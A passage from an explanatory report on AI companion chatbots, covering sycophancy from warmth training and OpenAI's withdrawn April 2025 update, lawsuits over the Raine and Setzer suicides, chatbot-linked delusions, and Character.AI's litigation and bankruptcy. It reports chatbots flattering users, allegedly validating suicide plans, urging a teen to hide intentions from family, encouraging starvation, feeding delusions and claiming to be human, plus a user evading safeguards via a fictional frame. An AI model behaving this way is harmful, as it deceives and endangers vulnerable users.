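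After a year of use, a companion may hold far more about its user than the two weeks of student queries or few invented messages used in these experiments, so they can't show whether its sycophancy would keep growing or level off. They do suggest that companies could reduce sycophancy without giving up memory, by recording corrections as well as opinions. Companies may also lose less than they think by using memory sparingly, since people in the British experiment didn't like a chatbot more when it remembered them.

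### Training a model to be warm

A chatbot can also be sycophantic from its first message because of its training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

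The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the original models. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when a false belief came with an emotional remark. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in its summary of the same title, gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call it "an interesting response".

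Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so warmth is the likely cause of the warm models' worse performance. The warm models' replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. This matters for companion apps because many presumably create a personality through instructions.

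The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and most did just as well on standard tests of knowledge and maths. A company that ran only those checks could release a warm model without noticing anything wrong. However, the main tests used questions with a definite answer, and people often ask companions questions that don't have one. Commercial training is also more elaborate than the training in this study, and might preserve accuracy better. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but they didn't test whether this works.

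The model's behaviour is fixed once training ends, so the effects of warmth training aren't drift, but they could look like drift to a user. Someone might ask a new companion about films in the first week and, in tears, about their medication in the sixth. The companion would be more likely to give false reassurance in the sixth week, even though the model hadn't changed.

A product update changes the model itself. Ibrahim and colleagues point to a "personality" update that OpenAI withdrew because it had made ChatGPT more sycophantic, and Replika altered its users' companions overnight in February 2023. Timing is the best clue for telling an update from the other causes. Drift within a conversation and accumulated notes affect users at different times, depending on what each has said. If thousands of people complain on the same day that their companion has become flattering or cold, the company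 has probably changed something.

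## ChatGPT as a confidant: flattery, delusion and suicide

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a general-purpose assistant, without the avatar and relationship settings that Replika offers, but many people came to treat it as a friend or therapist. A student who has been asking about chemistry can say in the same chat that he feels empty, and the program will usually answer with sympathy and a question.

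OpenAI was slow to plan for people using ChatGPT as a confidant. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun using it for "deeply personal advice" more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT by then, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 100 of them confided in it, that would be five million people.

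### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The 2025 statement explains how an update in April of that year made ChatGPT's main model, GPT-4o, noticeably more sycophantic. During one stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover matters such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In simplified form, the total score is

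R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight that OpenAI gives it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, a woman asks whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the candid reply wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60. A company can thus reward flattery unintentionally by changing the weights.

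The woman can press the button within seconds, but the restaurant may take a year to fail. OpenAI conceded this point in its first statement on the update, reproduced in a post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's pre-release checks mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But that trial relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to expose the problem. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the checks specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

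The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The withdrawn version had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish the model's weights, so outsiders can't check how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

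*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, described a similar failure two years earlier in a story called "The Cynical Email Helper". In the story, a technology company gives more than a billion users a tool that drafts replies to their emails and privately explains each draft. When Julia invites a user to a party at eight, the tool drafts a reply asking to come at nine. It explains that the user is seeing Kevin until 8:30 but doesn't need to tell Julia, who might be jealous or offended.

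The tool learns from whether people send the emails it drafts. People send more of them when the tool's explanation makes them nervous, because it then seems to be helping with a tricky situation. The tool gradually learns to encourage secrecy and fear of giving offence, and after some years a large part of the population is anxious and distrustful. Its makers wish they had asked users how they felt about their email, as well as measuring how much they used the tool.

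GPT-4o reassured people instead of alarming them, but in both cases training rewarded the user's immediate response. Critch and Russell also warn of "racketeering", in which a system that gains from engagement learns to create problems that make people rely on it more. A chatbot that discouraged a lonely man from phoning his brother would be an example, even if nobody intended it.

OpenAI denies that it wants to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks, though it did track whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are weaker evidence of usefulness for a confidant than for a spreadsheet program, since people who have become dependent also come back every day. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions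 with real people" as competition for ChatGPT.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations on his devices, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The claims in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) are allegations, and OpenAI disputes that it is to blame.

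Adam's early questions were about geometry, Spanish verbs and California's driving rules. In late autumn he asked why he felt lonely and bored but not depressed. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. When he later mentioned that his dog and his grandmother had died, ChatGPT offered to help him think of ways to remember them. The Raines allege that ChatGPT didn't suggest he see a mental health professional when he first opened up, and that it later presented itself as a better confidant than his family. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see".

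According to the complaint, Adam was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March. The Raines allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods from January, and later validated his plans and offered to draft a note. When he wrote that he wanted someone to discover what he intended and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep this from his family.

OpenAI's monitoring software scored every message for risk. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, but that OpenAI never stopped a conversation. An image Adam sent on his last night scored zero for self-harm risk, although he had been discussing suicide for months. If this is right, the software judged each item separately and missed a risk that would have been obvious to anyone who had read the whole exchange.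 According to the complaint, ChatGPT also mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam, but this count may include references to suicide hotlines.

The Raines also blame OpenAI's instructions to the model. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or end the conversation. They believe OpenAI did this to keep people engaged, though it may also have done so because a flat refusal can make a desperate person feel rejected. OpenAI gives different dates. It says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond supportively.

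In a court filing in November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death devastating but denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had looked for information elsewhere and got around safeguards by pretending he was writing about a character. He had told ChatGPT that people close to him ignored his cries for help.

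These points matter for deciding what caused Adam's death, but they don't fully answer the complaint. Safeguards exist for people who are already at risk, and if ChatGPT did tell a boy to hide his intentions from his parents, 100 referrals don't excuse it. But the Raines' lawyers chose the quotations from thousands of messages. The complete logs would show whether the quotations are representative, though not whether Adam would have lived without ChatGPT.

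On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. Researchers have since measured broadly similar shifts inside models.

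OpenAI's post gave no figures, but the Raines cite some from the company's safety report on GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. According to their complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single-prompt tests about self-harm instructions but 73.5 percent on multi-turn tests. The multi-turn tests may also have contained harder questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference.

### Delusions

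A chatbot that keeps agreeing may also strengthen delusions, false beliefs held firmly despite clear evidence against them. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. By August 2025 he had received many accounts from users, relatives and journalists. Newspapers call this "AI psychosis". It isn't a recognised diagnosis, and some psychiatrists dislike the name because the reports mostly describe delusions, not the hallucinations or disordered thinking that psychosis can also involve.

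The proposed mechanism is a loop between the user and the chatbot:

1. A man who has hardly slept for two nights types that he has noticed a pattern in car number plates.
2. The chatbot, which its maker has trained partly on approval, calls this perceptive and suggests what the pattern might mean.
3. The chatbot's next reply builds on this one and is likely to treat the pattern as real.
4. The man takes the agreement as a second opinion. In fact it is mostly his own idea in better prose, but it encourages him to go further.
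5. If the chatbot saves a note about his discovery, the idea can return in a new conversation.

A friend would probably get bored or worried eventually, and might call the man's sister. OpenAI's August 2025 post gives a similar example, in which someone feels invincible after two nights without sleep and says they can drive all day and night. The company wrote that ChatGPT might have taken this as play and reinforced the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

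Chat logs are the most direct evidence of this, because they show who introduced an idea and how the chatbot responded. In transcripts that journalists reviewed, ChatGPT told a man that the FBI was targeting him and that he could read CIA documents by telepathy. The problem extends beyond ChatGPT. In 2021 a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, and British prosecutors later said that his Replika companion had encouraged him.

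The clinical evidence is still limited. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, reported treating 12 patients in 2025 whose psychosis-like symptoms were tied to long chatbot use. Most were young adults with underlying vulnerabilities. Doctors at the same university described a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Cases like these show that delusions can occur alongside heavy chatbot use and can be about the chatbot itself. Without a comparison group, they can't show how often chatbots cause illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

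The illness may come before the heavy chatbot use. Someone who is becoming manic or psychotic often sleeps badly, withdraws from other people and has urgent ideas to share in the middle of the night, when a chatbot is available and other people are asleep. Heavy use would then be an early symptom. A lack of previous illness doesn't rule this out, because everyone who becomes ill has a first episode. More than 60 percent of the members of the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences, had no history of mental illness, but the members are self-selected, having decided that a chatbot was involved and looked for help.

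Many cases of psychosis would appear to be linked to ChatGPT even if chatbots had no effect. If one adult in 5,000 had a first psychotic episode each year, 180,000 of 900 million users would have one, and many of them would have discussed their beliefs with ChatGPT. Delusions have long involved current technology, such as the belief that the television is sending messages. Unlike a television, however, a chatbot replies, and a reply that agrees with a delusion and adds details could plausibly make the belief firmer or the episode longer.

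Assigning ill people to a flattering chatbot would be unethical, but a trial could give some patients leaving hospital a chatbot designed to question unusual beliefs gently, and compare their relapses with those of patients who got the usual advice. For now, there is good reason to think that chatbots sometimes worsen existing delusions, but the case that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker.

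### The retirement of GPT-4o

Many people loved GPT-4o for its warmth. When OpenAI made GPT-5 ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the menu. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25 percent less often than GPT-4o, and was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Some of what users missed in GPT-4o may have been behaviour that OpenAI was trying to remove.

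OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users again protested and petitioned. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, but given how many people use ChatGPT, that could be hundreds of thousands. Unlike Replika's users in 2023, they had some warning. Still, a widow who had talked to GPT-4o every night lost something she valued, even if the model had harmed other people.

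### The lawsuits

By then, other families had sued OpenAI. California's courts have grouped many of the suits into one proceeding in San Francisco. The proceeding arises from GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. On 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

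A central question, still in dispute at that point, was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can argue that its design was defective without having to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings, and according to the National Law Review, the court would decide the issue in the company's favour if it agreed. The Raines have also alleged negligence, though, so losing this argument might not end their case.

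AI companies may also rely on Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to the same article, this defence is highly unlikely to succeed because plaintiffs increasingly challenge design features. Companies could also argue that a chatbot's output is speech, which the US constitution protects.

A related case in federal court concerns a mentally ill man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. OpenAI had argued that it overlapped too much with a state case. The judge found that the state case might not resolve everything, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.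 His ruling didn't address whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

On 13 October 2026 a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action against OpenAI over its collection of children's data, and four more people or families sued the company the next day, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Gibson (2026) reports in *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* that the claims in three of those four suits range from negligence and invasion of privacy to deliberately aiding suicide.

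Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, brought one of the lawsuits after his 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in April 2026. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The suit alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT became a kind of philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas unprompted and romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers. Habib told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

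A word count is weak evidence of harm, since any discussion of ancient ethics would use those words. The date of Mathias's death is more important. He died after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o and introduced several new safeguards, so if the allegations are accurate, one unusually agreeable model can't be the whole explanation.

Other plaintiffs include a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Families of victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have sued over the shooter's violent conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that public relations officials overruled a recommendation by OpenAI's safety team to report the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

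The states' suits rest mainly on consumer protection law. Florida sued in June 2026. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. These share lawyers and, as Bernard and Hendrix point out, long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and assisting suicide. They also allege that it builds dependency through sycophancy and by imitating emotion. A state suing over misleading safety claims may have an easier task than the Raines, who have to connect ChatGPT's replies to one boy's death.

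In AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. It also called for industry-wide policies.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents can receive safety notifications about a teenager's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced a similar feature for adults, who would be able to name a trusted contact. These measures bring in another person, but the notifications don't help a teenager whose parents haven't linked their account to his, and an isolated adult may have nobody to name.

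The company also planned to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). In October 2025 it updated the default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update produced 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. The Decoder reported that, on the company's tests, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77 to 91 percent for suicide and from 50 to 97 percent for emotional dependence. OpenAI also said the model was more than 95 percent reliable in long, difficult conversations.

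In May 2026 OpenAI addressed the problem of judging messages separately. A model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations when there is a serious risk. For example, if someone talks about wanting to die on Monday and asks an innocent-looking question about medicines on Thursday, ChatGPT may connect the two. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and says they are not a general memory.

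In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company reports that safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent in long conversations and by 39 percent across separate ones, but it doesn't give the starting rates. A model that was already 95 percent reliable couldn't improve by 50 percent, so the tests in May must have been harder than those in October. The 95 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how safe ChatGPT is for someone in a real crisis.

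OpenAI has worked on predicting which users are under 18 and sending them to a more protected version of ChatGPT. In August 2026, it launched a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. AsiaOne reports that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found in October that some of these protections didn't work as intended. The group urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

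OpenAI responded to such criticism partly by saying that teenagers spend, on average, less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. But the average would be about 12 minutes even if 99 teenagers used it for ten minutes a day and one used it for 3.7 hours, as Adam Raine allegedly did. Laura Zimmerman, who directs research on young people and AI at Common Sense Media, also questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers.

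Independent tests of how stored memory affects sycophancy in OpenAI's newer models have produced mixed results, and they didn't involve people in crisis or months of conversation.

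## Character.AI and Meta: invented characters, children and impaired adults

On Character.AI, people can talk to a dragon queen, a school bully or a therapist, and another user may well have invented the character. People who confide in ChatGPT usually talk to the assistant that OpenAI designed. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021, and by January 2024 its site had 3.5 million visitors a day, most of them aged 16 to 30. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also offers invented characters, including some it created itself. Character.AI has faced a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy, and Meta has faced criticism over the death of a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man.

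### How a character platform works

Anyone can create a character on Character.AI by filling in a form with a name, a description and a "definition" of how the character behaves, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) explains. The creator can keep the character private or share it with everyone. Users can also write a "persona" for themselves, which affects how characters respond to them.

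Suppose someone creates Coach Brandt, a gymnastics coach who "has no patience for excuses", and adds a sample conversation in which he mocks a lazy pupil. The software places this text before each new conversation, much like a system prompt, and the model continues from it. When a girl tells Brandt that she missed training, he sneers at her, as his creator intended. But if she says that she feels fat and hasn't eaten since yesterday, the most likely reply may be another sneer, because nothing in Brandt's definition describes a coach who would notice an eating disorder.

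The model could drop the role, say that it is a computer program, and tell her where to get help. A company can train it to do this, or have separate software interrupt the conversation. But the girl may be writing a story about a cruel coach, and the interruption would then spoil it for no reason. Someone attached to a character may also take the change of voice as a rejection, as Replika's users did in 2023.

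As a compromise, the character could behave better without breaking the fiction. Brandt could tell her gruffly that there will be no training until she has eaten and spoken to a doctor. But she might treat this as part of the game too.

Several features of the site encourage users to forget they are talking to software. According to the allegations that the Florida court summarised, characters appear to type, stammer as if nervous, and say "Uhm" and "Heh", and many insist that they are real people when a user asks. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) calls this "designing for believability", meaning design that helps users suspend their disbelief about a companion's feelings and desires. The paper suggests it as one cause of harmful behaviour in companions, but leaves the testing to others.

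### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, who lived in Florida, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. The account below is based on the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's summary of her allegations. The court had to treat them as true at that stage of the case, and no trial has tested them.

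Sewell talked to many characters, among them a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He came to feel that he was in love with one of them, Daenerys Targaryen. Some of his conversations were sexual. In one exchange he told Daenerys that the world was cruel and he was meaningless in it, but that he would keep living so they could be together. The character asked him to stay faithful to her and ignore other women's interest in him.

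He spent more time alone, left his school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media. On 23 February his parents took his phone away until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it and told Daenerys that he would come home to her. He asked what she would say if he could come home right then. The character urged him to, and he died soon afterwards.

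These last messages don't mention suicide. The reply suited the story, since a fictional queen would naturally ask someone she loves to come home, but it was a terrible thing to send to this boy. Software that checked each message separately could easily have let it through, as OpenAI's allegedly did with the image Adam Raine sent on his last night.

It is harder to establish how much Character.AI contributed to his death. He had a diagnosed mood disorder and had just lost his phone, and his heavy use of the app could have been partly a symptom of his distress. According to the complaint, though, he began to decline within a couple of months of downloading it. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee in September 2025 that she was also concerned about chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

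### Is a character's reply speech?

AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech, barred every claim. Courts had repeatedly rejected lawsuits that blamed media companies for speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to kill himself. The defendants also argued that users have a right to receive what characters tell them.

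In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that Character.AI could defend its users' rights, just as a beer seller had once been allowed to defend the rights of young men barred by law from buying beer. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which have won constitutional protection. In her view, they hadn't explained how a language model's words resembled either.

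Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about how social media companies moderate posts. An algorithm that a company writes to remove posts supporting a certain view carries out a person's choice. If the company instead tells an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and lets the tool decide what qualifies, it's less clear that any person has chosen what to express. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of such a tool.

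FIRE, a free-speech organisation, urged the judge in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) to let a higher court review the issue immediately. It argued that putting words together into an intelligible message is the essence of speech, whatever technology is used. This is a serious objection, particularly for characters that users write. Coach Brandt's creator chose the character's opinions and tone, even if the model supplies the sentences. Barrett's distinction is more persuasive for a reply that neither the creator nor the company foresaw.

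### Is the app a product?

Garcia, like the families suing OpenAI, argued that the chatbot was a defective product. Courts generally don't count words and ideas as products, so a reader can't bring a product defect claim over a novel's contents. Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. She noted that a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a lawsuit alleging that the app distracted a driver and caused a crash.

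Under design, she listed the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. A court can consider these complaints about the app without judging any particular sentence. But she also listed characters' human mannerisms, and some of those, such as "Uhm", are words. Design and expression are even harder to separate with Coach Brandt. If he insults a girl's body, the insult is expression, but the company's failure to filter such insults looks like a design choice. A defendant could reply that the filter's only purpose is to suppress certain expressions.

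Most of Garcia's other claims survived too. Conway found it plausible that the company had created a foreseeable risk and owed users a duty to reduce it. She also allowed a deception claim based on characters that insist they are human, although Garcia hadn't specifically alleged that Sewell thought his therapist character was licensed. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact and the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell, not his mother.

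Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. It later supplied Character.AI with computing power, and in August 2024 rehired both founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Conway let the claims against Google continue on the theory that it had contributed a component and knowingly helped distribute a defective product. Garcia would still have had to prove this.

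### A settlement without a verdict

A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google before trial. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms weren't immediately available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

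Because the case settled, no court decided whether the app was defective or contributed to Sewell's death. A settlement isn't an admission, and a company may prefer to pay rather than face a jury in a case about a child's death. Conway's ruling is still useful to other plaintiffs, but it is one trial judge's preliminary decision and doesn't bind the California court considering the same question about ChatGPT.

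JURIST also quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who opposes liability without fault for AI. He argues that courts see the victims of a technology more easily than the people it helps, and so might discourage systems that do more good than harm. His argument is somewhat persuasive for an assistant that answers medical questions, but less so for an app without an age check, since the company could add one and keep most of the benefits.

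### Kentucky's allegations

The day after the Garcia filing, Kentucky became the first state to bring a chatbot harm case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the company and both founders, relies on consumer protection and data protection law, and alleges that the company takes advantage of children who can't tell real friends from artificial ones. WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reports that the state wants a court order against future deceptive and unfair practices.

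The state first filed the complaint with passages blacked out. In *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, Horwitz (2026) reported on the full version that October. One character allegedly told a user who was worried about their weight that they were "ugly as hell" and "a whale", and that they should starve themselves. Another allegedly encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025 a user complained to the company's help centre about a character that had dismissed them as a kid with a mental illness and told them to end their life.

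Replika's users also received insults, but the ones described here would be especially dangerous if the allegations are accurate. An insult about someone's weight is offensive on its own, but combined with advice to starve, it gives a person who already dislikes their body a reason to stop eating and apparent permission to do so.

Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, notes that the circumstances of the excerpted chats are unclear and that the state doesn't give the users' ages, though it alleges that some were children. A user might have chosen a character designed to be a bully, or spent an hour provoking it. That would help explain the insults, but it wouldn't make the advice safe, and a child looking for a sharp-tongued friend may not expect to be told to starve herself.

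The conversations took place in 2025, after the company had introduced a separate model for teenagers, filters for harmful content and a notice after an hour of continuous use. These measures failed if the users were teenagers, but those meant for teenagers may never have applied if the users were adults.

Character.AI has answered criticism mainly with assurances about safety and changes to the app. When Conway let Garcia's case proceed, the company said "We care deeply about the safety of our users", in a statement quoted by the Free Speech Center at MTSU. By the time Kentucky's full complaint appeared, the company had closed open-ended chat to minors and added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and couldn't, which is mildly encouraging, but one journalist's test can't cover a site with so many characters.

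### Closing the chats to teenagers

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban took effect on 25 November. Teenagers could still read their old conversations and make videos and images. The company acknowledged questions about "how teens do, and should, interact with this new technology".

Many users had already disliked the milder restrictions that came before the ban. When the company introduced its teenage model in December 2024 and deleted characters that broke its rules, some complained that the remaining characters were too restricted and had lost their personality. The Wall Street Journal reported that teenagers facing the ban were saying tearful goodbyes to their characters. But the company gave them four weeks' notice and reduced their daily chat time in stages.

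A complete ban also ends harmless conversations. A 16-year-old who used the site to write pirate stories lost access to open-ended chat, as did a 14-year-old who was in love with a character. The company could have banned only romance and sex, but it would have had to detect them reliably in stories that can turn romantic within a few messages. A ban on all open-ended chat is easier to enforce, provided the company knows who is under 18.

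Parents may make their own exceptions to age limits. Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that he let his six-year-old daughter use the app through his account while he supervised her. Supervised use is probably safer than leaving a teenager alone with the app late at night, but an account in an adult's name doesn't show who is typing.

### Bankruptcy and the sale of the characters

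Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if nobody made a suitable offer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property.

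Kentucky's complaint can't be the whole reason for the bankruptcy filing, though the filing came days after the complaint was publicized. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) refers to an agreement with Disney dated 18 September. In court the company also cited the high cost of developing AI entertainment. The lawsuits clearly hurt the company, but it may have been in financial trouble even without them.

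In bankruptcy, Character.AI put its app and user data, including private conversations, up for sale. The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge required it to name the investment firm Octave Advisors. Attorneys general from 42 states and territories moved to block the sale. They said the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

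Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. The court still had to approve both deals at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

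Character.AI denies that this is a sale of data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will run the platform, that users will keep their characters and chat histories, and that no account belonging to someone under 18 will be transferred. Excluding those accounts is a considerable improvement for children, but it depends on the company knowing its users' ages. It also doesn't obviously cover someone who confided in a character at 15 and has since turned 18.

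The sale probably prevents a sudden loss for adult users, because a shutdown would have ended every relationship on the site at once. Knox and colleagues include "vulnerability to product sunsetting", the risk that a companion's maker may discontinue it, among the harmful traits they discuss in detail. The new owner can still change the characters. The company has also asked to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, so someone harmed before the sale might have to seek compensation from whatever remains of the old company.

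### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published two investigations of Meta's chatbots by Jeff Horwitz. One concerned an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. The company's legal, public policy and engineering teams had approved it.

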